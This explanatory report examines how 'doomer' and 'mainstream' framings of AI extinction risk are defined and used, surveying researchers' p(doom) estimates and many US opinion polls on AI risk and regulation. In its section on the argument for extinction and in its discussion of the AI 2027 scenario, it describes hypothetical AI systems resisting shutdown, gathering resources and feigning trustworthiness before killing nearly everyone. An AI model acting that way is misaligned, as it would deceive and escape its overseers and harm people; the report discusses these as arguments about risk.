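# Doomer and mainstream framings of AI risk, and their effect on the public, researchers and AI companies

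## What "doomer" and "mainstream" mean in arguments about AI risk

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), a *doomer* is someone who takes seriously the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity. The word is mostly pejorative, and people called doomers use it less than their opponents do. Speakers usually contrast it with *mainstream*, which they apply to whatever view they consider ordinary or respectable. Both words are ambiguous, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether one of them is a doomer or whether her view has become mainstream.

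Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, puts researchers off, spurs companies to race, or makes their products seem more impressive. Others credit it with rousing the public and restraining companies. Testing these claims requires first settling who counts as a doomer and which mainstream doomers fall outside.

### Framing, existential risk and p(doom)

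*Framing* means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue, which can change how people judge it without changing the facts. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* describes the work of Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, who asked an AI model to judge whether people were trustworthy from photographs of their faces alone. He found that racial bias often influenced the answers. McCrosky counts such bias among the current harms that deserve more concern than they get. A person worried about extinction could present the same finding as evidence that developers do not control what their models learn, and argue that this will matter more as models grow more powerful.

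Most arguments about AI risk use one of three framings. The *extinction framing* presents AI chiefly as a threat to human survival. The *present-harms framing* focuses on harms already occurring, such as bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss. The *normal-technology framing* treats AI as a technology that spreads gradually and that societies can govern by ordinary means.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as people surviving but never regaining the power to decide what happens to them. Surveys often ask about both together. For example, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers with publications at leading AI venues and asked some of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

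*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The shorthand seems to date from a 2009 comment on an internet forum. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and several eminent scientists began to warn about the risk.

P(doom) figures are often not comparable, because people define "doom" differently and attach different conditions to their estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *The three main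 doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His figure includes damage done by people, organisations and states as well as by the model itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, appears in such lists at 46% or 50%, which is his estimate of the chance that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives 50% if someone builds superintelligence.

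One person can honestly give two different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, appears at 50% in one list and 10–20% in another because he has given both figures: more than 50% as his own impression, and 10–20% after allowing for colleagues who disagree with him. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, scores that gibe in Pinker's favour. The gibe is a good reason not to treat 46% and 50% as different findings, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who plainly expect different things to happen.

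### The argument for extinction

The argument starts from the progress of AI models, each generation of which has been more capable than the last. Alexander (2026) insists in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this progress to stop just short of the human level. Developers will therefore at some point build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They train models rather than writing aims into them line by line, and they have no method of *alignment* (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend) that they know will work on a system more capable than they are. A superintelligence whose aims differed somewhat from the intended ones would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both help with almost any aim. It could harm people without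 hating them, because, in an image of Eliezer Yudkowsky's that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites, they consist of atoms that the AI could use for something else. Since the system would outmatch its makers, they would get no second attempt. In a slower version of the argument, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others call gradual disempowerment, economies, governments and cultures each come to depend less on human participation, and people lose control of all of them even if no AI is hostile.

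### Three kinds of doomer

The word "doomer" predates the debate about AI. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, the point after which world oil production would decline. Members swapped advice on surviving the collapse they expected. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. The word then spread to arguments about climate change. Jonathan Franzen's 2019 essay in *The New Yorker*, which argued that nobody could now avert catastrophe, brought it to general readers, and the climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist framing," arguing that it leads to the same inaction as denial. By the time people applied the word to AI, it already suggested giving up. That doesn't fit most of the people now called AI doomers, who want governments or companies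 to act, often drastically.

People use "doomer" to describe three different beliefs about AI. Some call a person a doomer for thinking extinction is *plausible* enough to act on, even with an estimate of only 5% or 10%. Others reserve the word for people who think extinction is *probable*, meaning more likely than not. Still others mean people who think it is *inevitable*, whatever anyone does. One critic of the label had assumed it meant a p(doom) above 80%, then asked around at a party and got several different definitions.

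These beliefs are easy to confuse in an argument, which does harm because they support different responses. Someone who finds extinction plausible can consistently support both safety research and continued development, as many people at AI companies do. People who think it probable usually call for a halt. Believing it inevitable gives no reason to campaign for anything. Showing that catastrophe is not inevitable therefore doesn't weaken the case for precaution, and conceding a 10% risk of catastrophe is not the same as predicting it.

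Whether someone is called a doomer also depends on more than how likely they think human extinction is. Effective accelerationists want AI companies to build as fast as possible. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied the AI safety scene around San Francisco, told TechTarget that they would think it good even if AI wiped out humanity, because intelligence itself would advance. An accelerationist with that view might consider extinction as likely as doomers do, but wouldn't be called a doomer.

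The main argument against using the word "doomer" is that it turns a belief into an identity. The label describes a person rather than their estimate of the risk, and people are less willing to leave a group than to revise an estimate when the evidence changes, so both sides end up defending a camp. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, calls the word "basically a group signifier" that accelerationists in particular use to dismiss people with concerns about AI risk. The name also comes from outside the group, and Kaplan had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer.

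Defenders of the word "doomer" reply that a real cluster of people and beliefs needs a name, and that no better one has caught on. "AI safety" also covers work that has little to do with extinction. "AI pessimist" would include the linguist Emily Bender, who criticises AI and doomers equally harshly. Some of those concerned proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few people adopted it. "Doomer" has also become somewhat less pejorative, and staff at several organisations that work on AI risk use it among themselves without hostility. The essay *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* uses it as a neutral description of the whole coalition that opposes AI development for fear of extinction. Both sides have a point. When an argument depends on what somebody believes, "she puts the risk at 20%" takes a few more words but avoids the problem.

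### How a fringe view gained standing

In March 2023 a sceptic could still attribute fear of extinction to a lack of knowledge. Pinker did so in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted with approval. He called the discussions "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and several other fields, and blamed a community that piled one dubious assumption on another.

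Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it in full. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

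The sentence was short and gave no mechanism, date, probability or policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at 5% or 95% could all sign it. Signing committed them only to the belief that extinction is plausible enough to act on. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war placed AI among dangers that governments already treat as their responsibility. After May 2023, critics could no longer attribute the fear to ignorance of the field, and had to explain why so many of its leading figures shared it. One explanation that spread was that company heads were hyping their products.

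The signatures showed that the prediction was taken seriously, but they did not make it more likely to be true or oblige the company heads to do anything. It continued to be taken seriously. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study in which 241 AI models were given a survey question meant for AI researchers, opened with the observation that the possibility of extinction had moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate.

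### Mainstream among whom?

In that observation, "mainstream" means that respectable people discuss the question, which doesn't mean they agree on the answer. When speakers call an answer mainstream, they may mean that most of the public believes it, that it is the usual view among AI researchers, or that journalists and officials assume it without feeling any need to defend it.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Answering "somewhat likely" in a poll commits a person to much less than a p(doom) of 60% would, so the result doesn't show that most Americans are doomers of the stronger kind, who find extinction probable. Few of them behave as if they were. 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat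 helpful, and according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Americans want to slow the development of AI but not to stop it.

Researchers typically give lower odds, treating extinction as plausible but not probable. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, fielded in 2023, the 1,321 researchers who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was pulled up by a minority who gave very large numbers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarises a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which over half gave 10% or more. If the samples are comparable, the median answer at least doubled in about a year. In a survey reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced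 systems.

Neither group resembles the people who attend events about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience a version of the same question before a public event at Harvard University. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. Because attendees chose to come and the wording differed slightly, the result is weak evidence of what the public or the profession thinks. It does suggest how someone who often attends such events might come to think a p(doom) of 50% is ordinary.

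Press and government have moved in different directions. When generative AI seemed to have plateaued, TechTarget introduced the subject as "hype" and sensationalism. In September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the odds of human extinction above one in ten, and the BBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and Axios covered the story. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading figures in the field supported the warning, including Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Within weeks there was a backlash, whose supporters described concern about AI safety as a paid influence campaign and argued for leaving the technology unregulated. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), which is hostile to the backlash, reports that its supporters' arguments had won over several politicians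 and gained influence in the White House.

In the autumn of 2026, Americans could describe any of three views of AI risk as mainstream. In polls, the majority view was that AI will probably destroy humanity. Most AI researchers were less pessimistic, though far from dismissive, and the White House was listening to people who thought the worry was a fabrication.

### Present harms and normal technology

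Advocates of the present-harms framing often call their field AI ethics, to distinguish it from AI safety. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that "there's already unsafe AI right now" and listed bias, fairness, transparency and accountability as problems that need attention today. Bender, also at Washington, argues that conversations that overlook such problems are dangerous and a privilege of people AI does not yet hurt. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, says the communities most concerned with extinction are disproportionately white, male and wealthy. These arguments are about which problems should come first and who gets to decide. A person can accept all of them and still think AI might one day kill everyone, though McCrosky and Shah doubt that. McCrosky's doubt relied on the plateau, which later models have surpassed.

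The normal-technology framing, a view of what AI is and how fast it can change the world, is best known from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish between advancing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Firms and public bodies have to change their habits, rules and training before they can adopt a product. Because adoption sets the pace, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades, leaving time for correction. They also expect people to stay in control of AI systems by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system may do. In policy, they prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb failures and misuse, to keeping the technology in a few hands.

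The blog post *against doom and pause ai* reaches a similar position by comparing AI to laboratory science. It argues that AI carries substantial risk, perhaps more than other sciences, but does not differ from them in kind. Physical controls will work less well, because AI has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples to lock up. The post argues that other usual remedies, such as safety evaluations and release criteria, still apply, and that a campaign for a total ban gets in their way. The disagreement with the extinction framing is narrower than the slogans suggest. It is mainly about whether AI systems will stay within human control long enough for people to learn from mistakes, which the argument for extinction denies.

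### Hard cases

Hinton and Bengio are doomers in the sense that they find extinction plausible enough to act on. Bengio has put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, which includes catastrophes caused by people using AI against one another. Both are also mainstream among researchers, both because of their eminence and because an estimate of 10–20% is unremarkable in a profession where over half give at least 10%. Contrasting "doomers" with "AI scientists" therefore overlooks two of the most honoured AI scientists.

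Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the person most people picture when they hear the word "doomer". His p(doom) is above 95%, but he does not think extinction is inevitable. The title of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes extinction conditional on someone building superintelligence, and nobody has to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise says that avoiding extinction would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate, and a fatalist would have no reason to propose that.

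Some people give alarming odds of human extinction from AI and still work on it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Both find extinction plausible, though neither figure implies that it is probable. If "doomer" means an opponent of building AI, the word does not fit either of them.

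Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a pessimist about AI but not a doomer, because he considers human extinction very unlikely. He became known in this debate for finding simple questions that language models failed, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one more. He has warned for years about disinformation and unreliable systems, and in 2023 he urged the US Senate to regulate AI. People who want no regulation therefore have little reason to distinguish him from doomers.

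Pinker himself has tried to draw such a line in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The essay opens with *AI 2027*, a doom scenario in which a superintelligence waits until its makers trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he had stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, though the letter's headline summary described the dangers of AI as real. His main objection is to the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.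 Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers that the models best at one mental task tend to be the best at others too, and that his case requires only that a later model be smarter than an earlier one.

Pinker's distinction works well for sorting claims. A model can leak private data or help a fraudster without threatening human survival, and someone can work on those harms while dismissing the risk of extinction. The distinction works less well for sorting people. Hubinger's job is AI safety, and extinction is one of the dangers he works on. Alexander puts the risk between one in five and one in three, yet he wrote an essay on why he is "not as much of a doomer" as others, apparently reserving the word for people who think extinction is probable. Robbins, who read the two men's exchange as satire, noted that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should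 regulate it but not ban it.

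## What the public believes about extinction from AI

Polls about extinction from AI may measure whether people agree that the risk exists, whether they worry about it, or its *salience*, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how high they rank it against other problems. Most Americans now agree that there is some risk and many worry about it, but very few rank it among the top problems. People who argue over whether the public has turned doomer often quote one of these measurements as if it were another.

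### Belief without priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

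By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. They were roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to kill everyone seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. The phrase "Don't care" in Jain's title overstates this result. Voters could choose only two issues, and may have picked problems they expected to face this year or ones they thought a politician could solve. Either explanation would fit the small turnout at protests against AI.

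AI has also ranked low among possible causes of extinction. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In a follow-up poll, more people worried about each of at least four other possible causes than about AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025, respondents could pick up to three of the most likely causes, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

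### How wording turns one opinion into three results

Three widely quoted polls seem to show fear of extinction rising quickly. In the Yahoo News poll of October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First ran for POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026. In that poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

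The three results do not form a trend, because the pollsters asked about different things. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%. If Yahoo asked her whether this is likely, she would say no. If Public First asked her how large the risk is, she would say "moderate" or "significant", since a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying is a large risk by most standards. She would also be concerned that future systems could *potentially threaten* survival, which is a weaker claim than that they will end it. She therefore falls outside the 53% but inside the 63% and the 73%. Polls could produce all three figures in that order even if nobody changed their mind for a year.

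The totals also depend on which answers a pollster or headline writer counts. The POLITICO figure drops from 63% to 37% without the "moderate" answers, and the Quinnipiac University Poll figure drops from 73% to 38% if only the very concerned are counted. So the two September polls found nearly the same share of people who feel strongly, and their headline figures differ mainly in how many milder answers they include.

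Comparing other pairs of these polls also gives implausible trends. Yahoo's 53% in October 2025 and Jain's 27% the following June both count people who thought the end of humanity likely, so reading them as a series would mean that belief halved in eight months. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. Another pollster got 64% in late September, after weeks of alarming news. Reading those two results as a trend would suggest that the news had reassured people, which seems unlikely.

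A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous in YouGov's question. Respondents could take it as asking how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they would find extinction if it happened. So of two people who both put the risk at 1%, one could honestly answer "not at all" and the other "very".

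People also differ in what they think of when they hear "AI". Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in February which type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. Public First asked about "advanced AI" and Quinnipiac about future systems, which steers respondents away from today's chatbots. YouGov's question on the end of the human race says "AI". In March 2026, YouGov asked a broader version about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That was a smaller share than had been concerned about AI alone in 2023, although anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should logically fear that a technology will. Opinion may have changed between the two dates, but naming a particular danger may also make it easier to worry about.

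### What repeated questions show

Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI give only a snapshot of opinion, and that few pollsters have put the same question to similar samples at different times. The best available series on extinction is YouGov's question about AI and the end of the human race, and concern has not risen steadily. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% on 20 November 2023, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. It was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, reported by MarketingProfs. Among respondents to that survey who said they knew a great deal about AI, the share was 49%, so the worry did not come only from people who knew little about the subject.

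The first two readings were taken before and after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. The statement put extinction on front pages around the world, but slightly fewer Americans were worried in November than before it. Any rise in concern seems to have faded by then.

Concern then rose again. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, and that more expected AI to harm society. But not every fear about AI grew over those months, since fewer people expected it to cut the number of jobs in their own industry.

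Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives, a difference that a national average would hide. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the 19-point rise among liberals, since it would account for only about eight points even if each poll had included just 300 of them.

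Polls about AI in general show that public opinion worsened mostly before September 2026. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The poll had 1,397 respondents, 80% of whom were concerned about AI to some degree (Texas Scorecard, 2026). By late September, after that month's warnings, the harm figure was 53%, so it had not risen further since March. The question covers only daily life, however, and people could have become more afraid of where AI is leading without changing their answer.

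Other repeated polls also turned more negative before the autumn. Semafor describes a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) says attitudes cooled, most sharply among young adults, after two years of improvement. Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI in late 2025, up seven points in two years. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Using AI did not seem to calm people much, since 48% of daily users were also worried.

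Answers to Pew's repeated question have changed least. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of 3,488 adults in June 2026. This is not a clear change, since the later poll alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share who were more excited went from 10% to 9%.

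YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of warnings from the industry, found that worry was also rising in Britain, where voters don't take their views on technology from American parties. American party politics may explain why US liberals and conservatives have diverged, but it is unlikely to be the only reason worry has grown.

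### What people fear most

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Respondents were comparing the two concerns, so the 52% may also worry about autonomous AI. In a poll published on 18 September, CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Quinnipiac question also doesn't separate fear of extinction from fear of lesser harms, since someone who chose misuse may have been thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus or a fraudster with a cloned voice.

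Surveys that ask about many concerns suggest that most people's worries are closer to fraud than to extinction. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, a group that studies psychology and decision-making, asked participants to rate sixteen concerns about AI. They rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control well above the rest, which had similar ratings. Participants generally worried more about society than about themselves, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves. In YouGov's March 2026 survey on technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race.

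People care at least as much about jobs as about keeping AI under control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Worry about jobs and worry about extinction both lead people to support controlling AI, which is one reason many more people support control than expect extinction.

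### What people want done

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and more prefer slowing down. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four positions on what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found a preference for slowing over stopping, as the previous section noted.

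Support for a halt depends heavily on whether respondents can choose a slowdown instead. People who would prefer a slowdown seem to choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue. When POLITICO's pollster offered two main options, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults backed a pause, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, regulated development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, published that survey, so its figures deserve more caution than those of a pollster with no stake in the answer.

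Most Americans already preferred caution on AI before the September news. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% preferred careful development, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% preferred speed, even if companies made more mistakes. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives fuller results from the AP-NORC poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

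More people support regulation than support any particular speed of AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that, in the same poll, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first. The Rutgers survey presented the alternative more attractively, as minimal regulation "to promote innovation", but 59% still favored strict regulation and 25% opposed it. In most of these questions the drawback of caution is delay, which many respondents don't mind. Opponents of a slowdown usually warn about losing to China instead. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said that competing with China was highly important. That is far fewer than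 said so about human control, but enough to suggest that a question that made people choose between the two would produce a closer result.

People want someone to restrain AI companies, but they don't know whom to trust with the job. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In a poll on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Respondents could say yes to several motives. 78% said the companies wanted more power for themselves, 78% said they wanted to replace human workers, and 71% said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Even so, about half of the respondents in the POLITICO poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% called such statements marketing.

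Confidence in politicians on AI is also low. Asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither could do a good job. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, found that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and that voters also had little faith in either party to deal with those risks.

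### The partisan split

Democrats now worry more than Republicans on nearly every question, but the size of the gap depends on the question.

| Question | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety over innovation (mid-September 2026) | 80% of Democrats | 73% of Republicans | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (13–15 September 2026) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
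| Concerned about AI ending the human race (September 2026) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast (24–28 September 2026) | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans | 22 |
| Risks of AI are "very serious" (18–21 September 2026) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The first row comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, and the last from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The others come from the POLITICO, YouGov and AP-NORC polls described above. The partisan gap is small when a question is about what the government should value, and wider when it is about how alarmed to be or whether present policy is failing. This may be because a Republican can want AI to be safe without criticising anybody, while "too fast" sounds like a complaint about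 how the country is going under a Republican president. Shawn Patterson Jr. of the Annenberg Public Policy Center had good reason to say that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", because majorities across the political spectrum told the center's interviewers that the government had done too little.

Political scientists often explain splits of this kind by saying that most people have little time to study an issue, so they adopt the position of politicians they trust. These *party cues* can also push voters away from a position when a leader they dislike supports it. The clearest cue on AI has come from President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about existential risk, as The Express Tribune reports, and has argued against slowing down because it would give China an advantage.

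The history of the split partly fits this explanation. In late 2024, when a Democrat was still president, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, according to Rutgers University. Attitudes have shifted along party lines since then. If the left were naturally more afraid of AI, that should have been visible before the change of president, but YouGov's figures from 2023 show liberals slightly less concerned about extinction than conservatives.

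Political cues don't fully explain this pattern. Trump's message that the danger is unreal should have made his supporters less afraid, but conservatives were as afraid in 2026 as in 2023, and only liberals became more afraid. Perhaps his message offset a rise that would otherwise have happened among conservatives too, or perhaps liberals became more worried because he and his allies in the industry were not. Cues may also have had little effect. Liberals may have come to distrust AI companies more, and some people will have changed their political identification over the three years.

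Many Republicans also seem not to have received the cue. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the president's work overall, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure about it. Asked whether he puts innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and the rest didn't know. So many Republicans who want safety to come first either believe that Trump agrees with them or don't know what he thinks. If the issue becomes more prominent, some of them will discover the disagreement, and the party-cue account predicts that they will mostly change their minds about AI rather than about Trump.

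The two September polls on Trump's handling of AI again show how much question format matters. In the AP-NORC poll, which left less room for uncertainty, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. The figures were lower in *Trump and AI*, at 19% and 52%, because 29% said they were not sure.

Cues from the Democratic side are more recent. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked for less. He wanted mandatory safeguards and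 a testing regime, which are much closer than a ban to what most voters tell pollsters they want. "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", he said in a statement that Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported alongside the POLITICO result.

The partisan split predates the bill. In YouGov's March survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned about a technology ending the human race. The bill could still widen the gap. Once a ban on superintelligence is known as Sanders' idea, conservatives who privately fear extinction have a reason to keep quiet about it or talk themselves out of it. An experiment could test this by showing people the same warning, attributed to Trump, to Sanders or to no one. If people take cues from politicians, the attribution should change answers most among loyal partisans who follow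 the news.

### Could the September warnings have changed opinion?

There were unusually many warnings about AI in September 2026, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and calls from the heads of the leading companies for a slower pace. Most of the polls that followed can't show whether the warnings changed public opinion, although commentators linked the polls' alarming headlines to them. Pollsters asked the questions only after the warnings. They often write a question when an issue gets into the news, so they have no record of what the public thought the month before.

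We could credit the warnings with a shift in opinion only if one pollster had asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them. Among American polls, Quinnipiac's question on harm and good comes closest, but its earlier result was six months old, and the answers did not change. YouGov's split by ideology did change, but it compares September 2026 with 2023, and concern in that series was already rising again in 2025. Some or all of the rise among liberals may therefore have happened by August.

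The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a better baseline, because it surveyed a panel in February and March and then questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, before the warnings began. If its researchers question the same people again, they can see who changed their minds, which surveys of separate samples cannot show. Even Pew, whose methods are among the most careful, reworded its question about how much people had heard about AI, so its 2026 answers are harder to compare with earlier ones.

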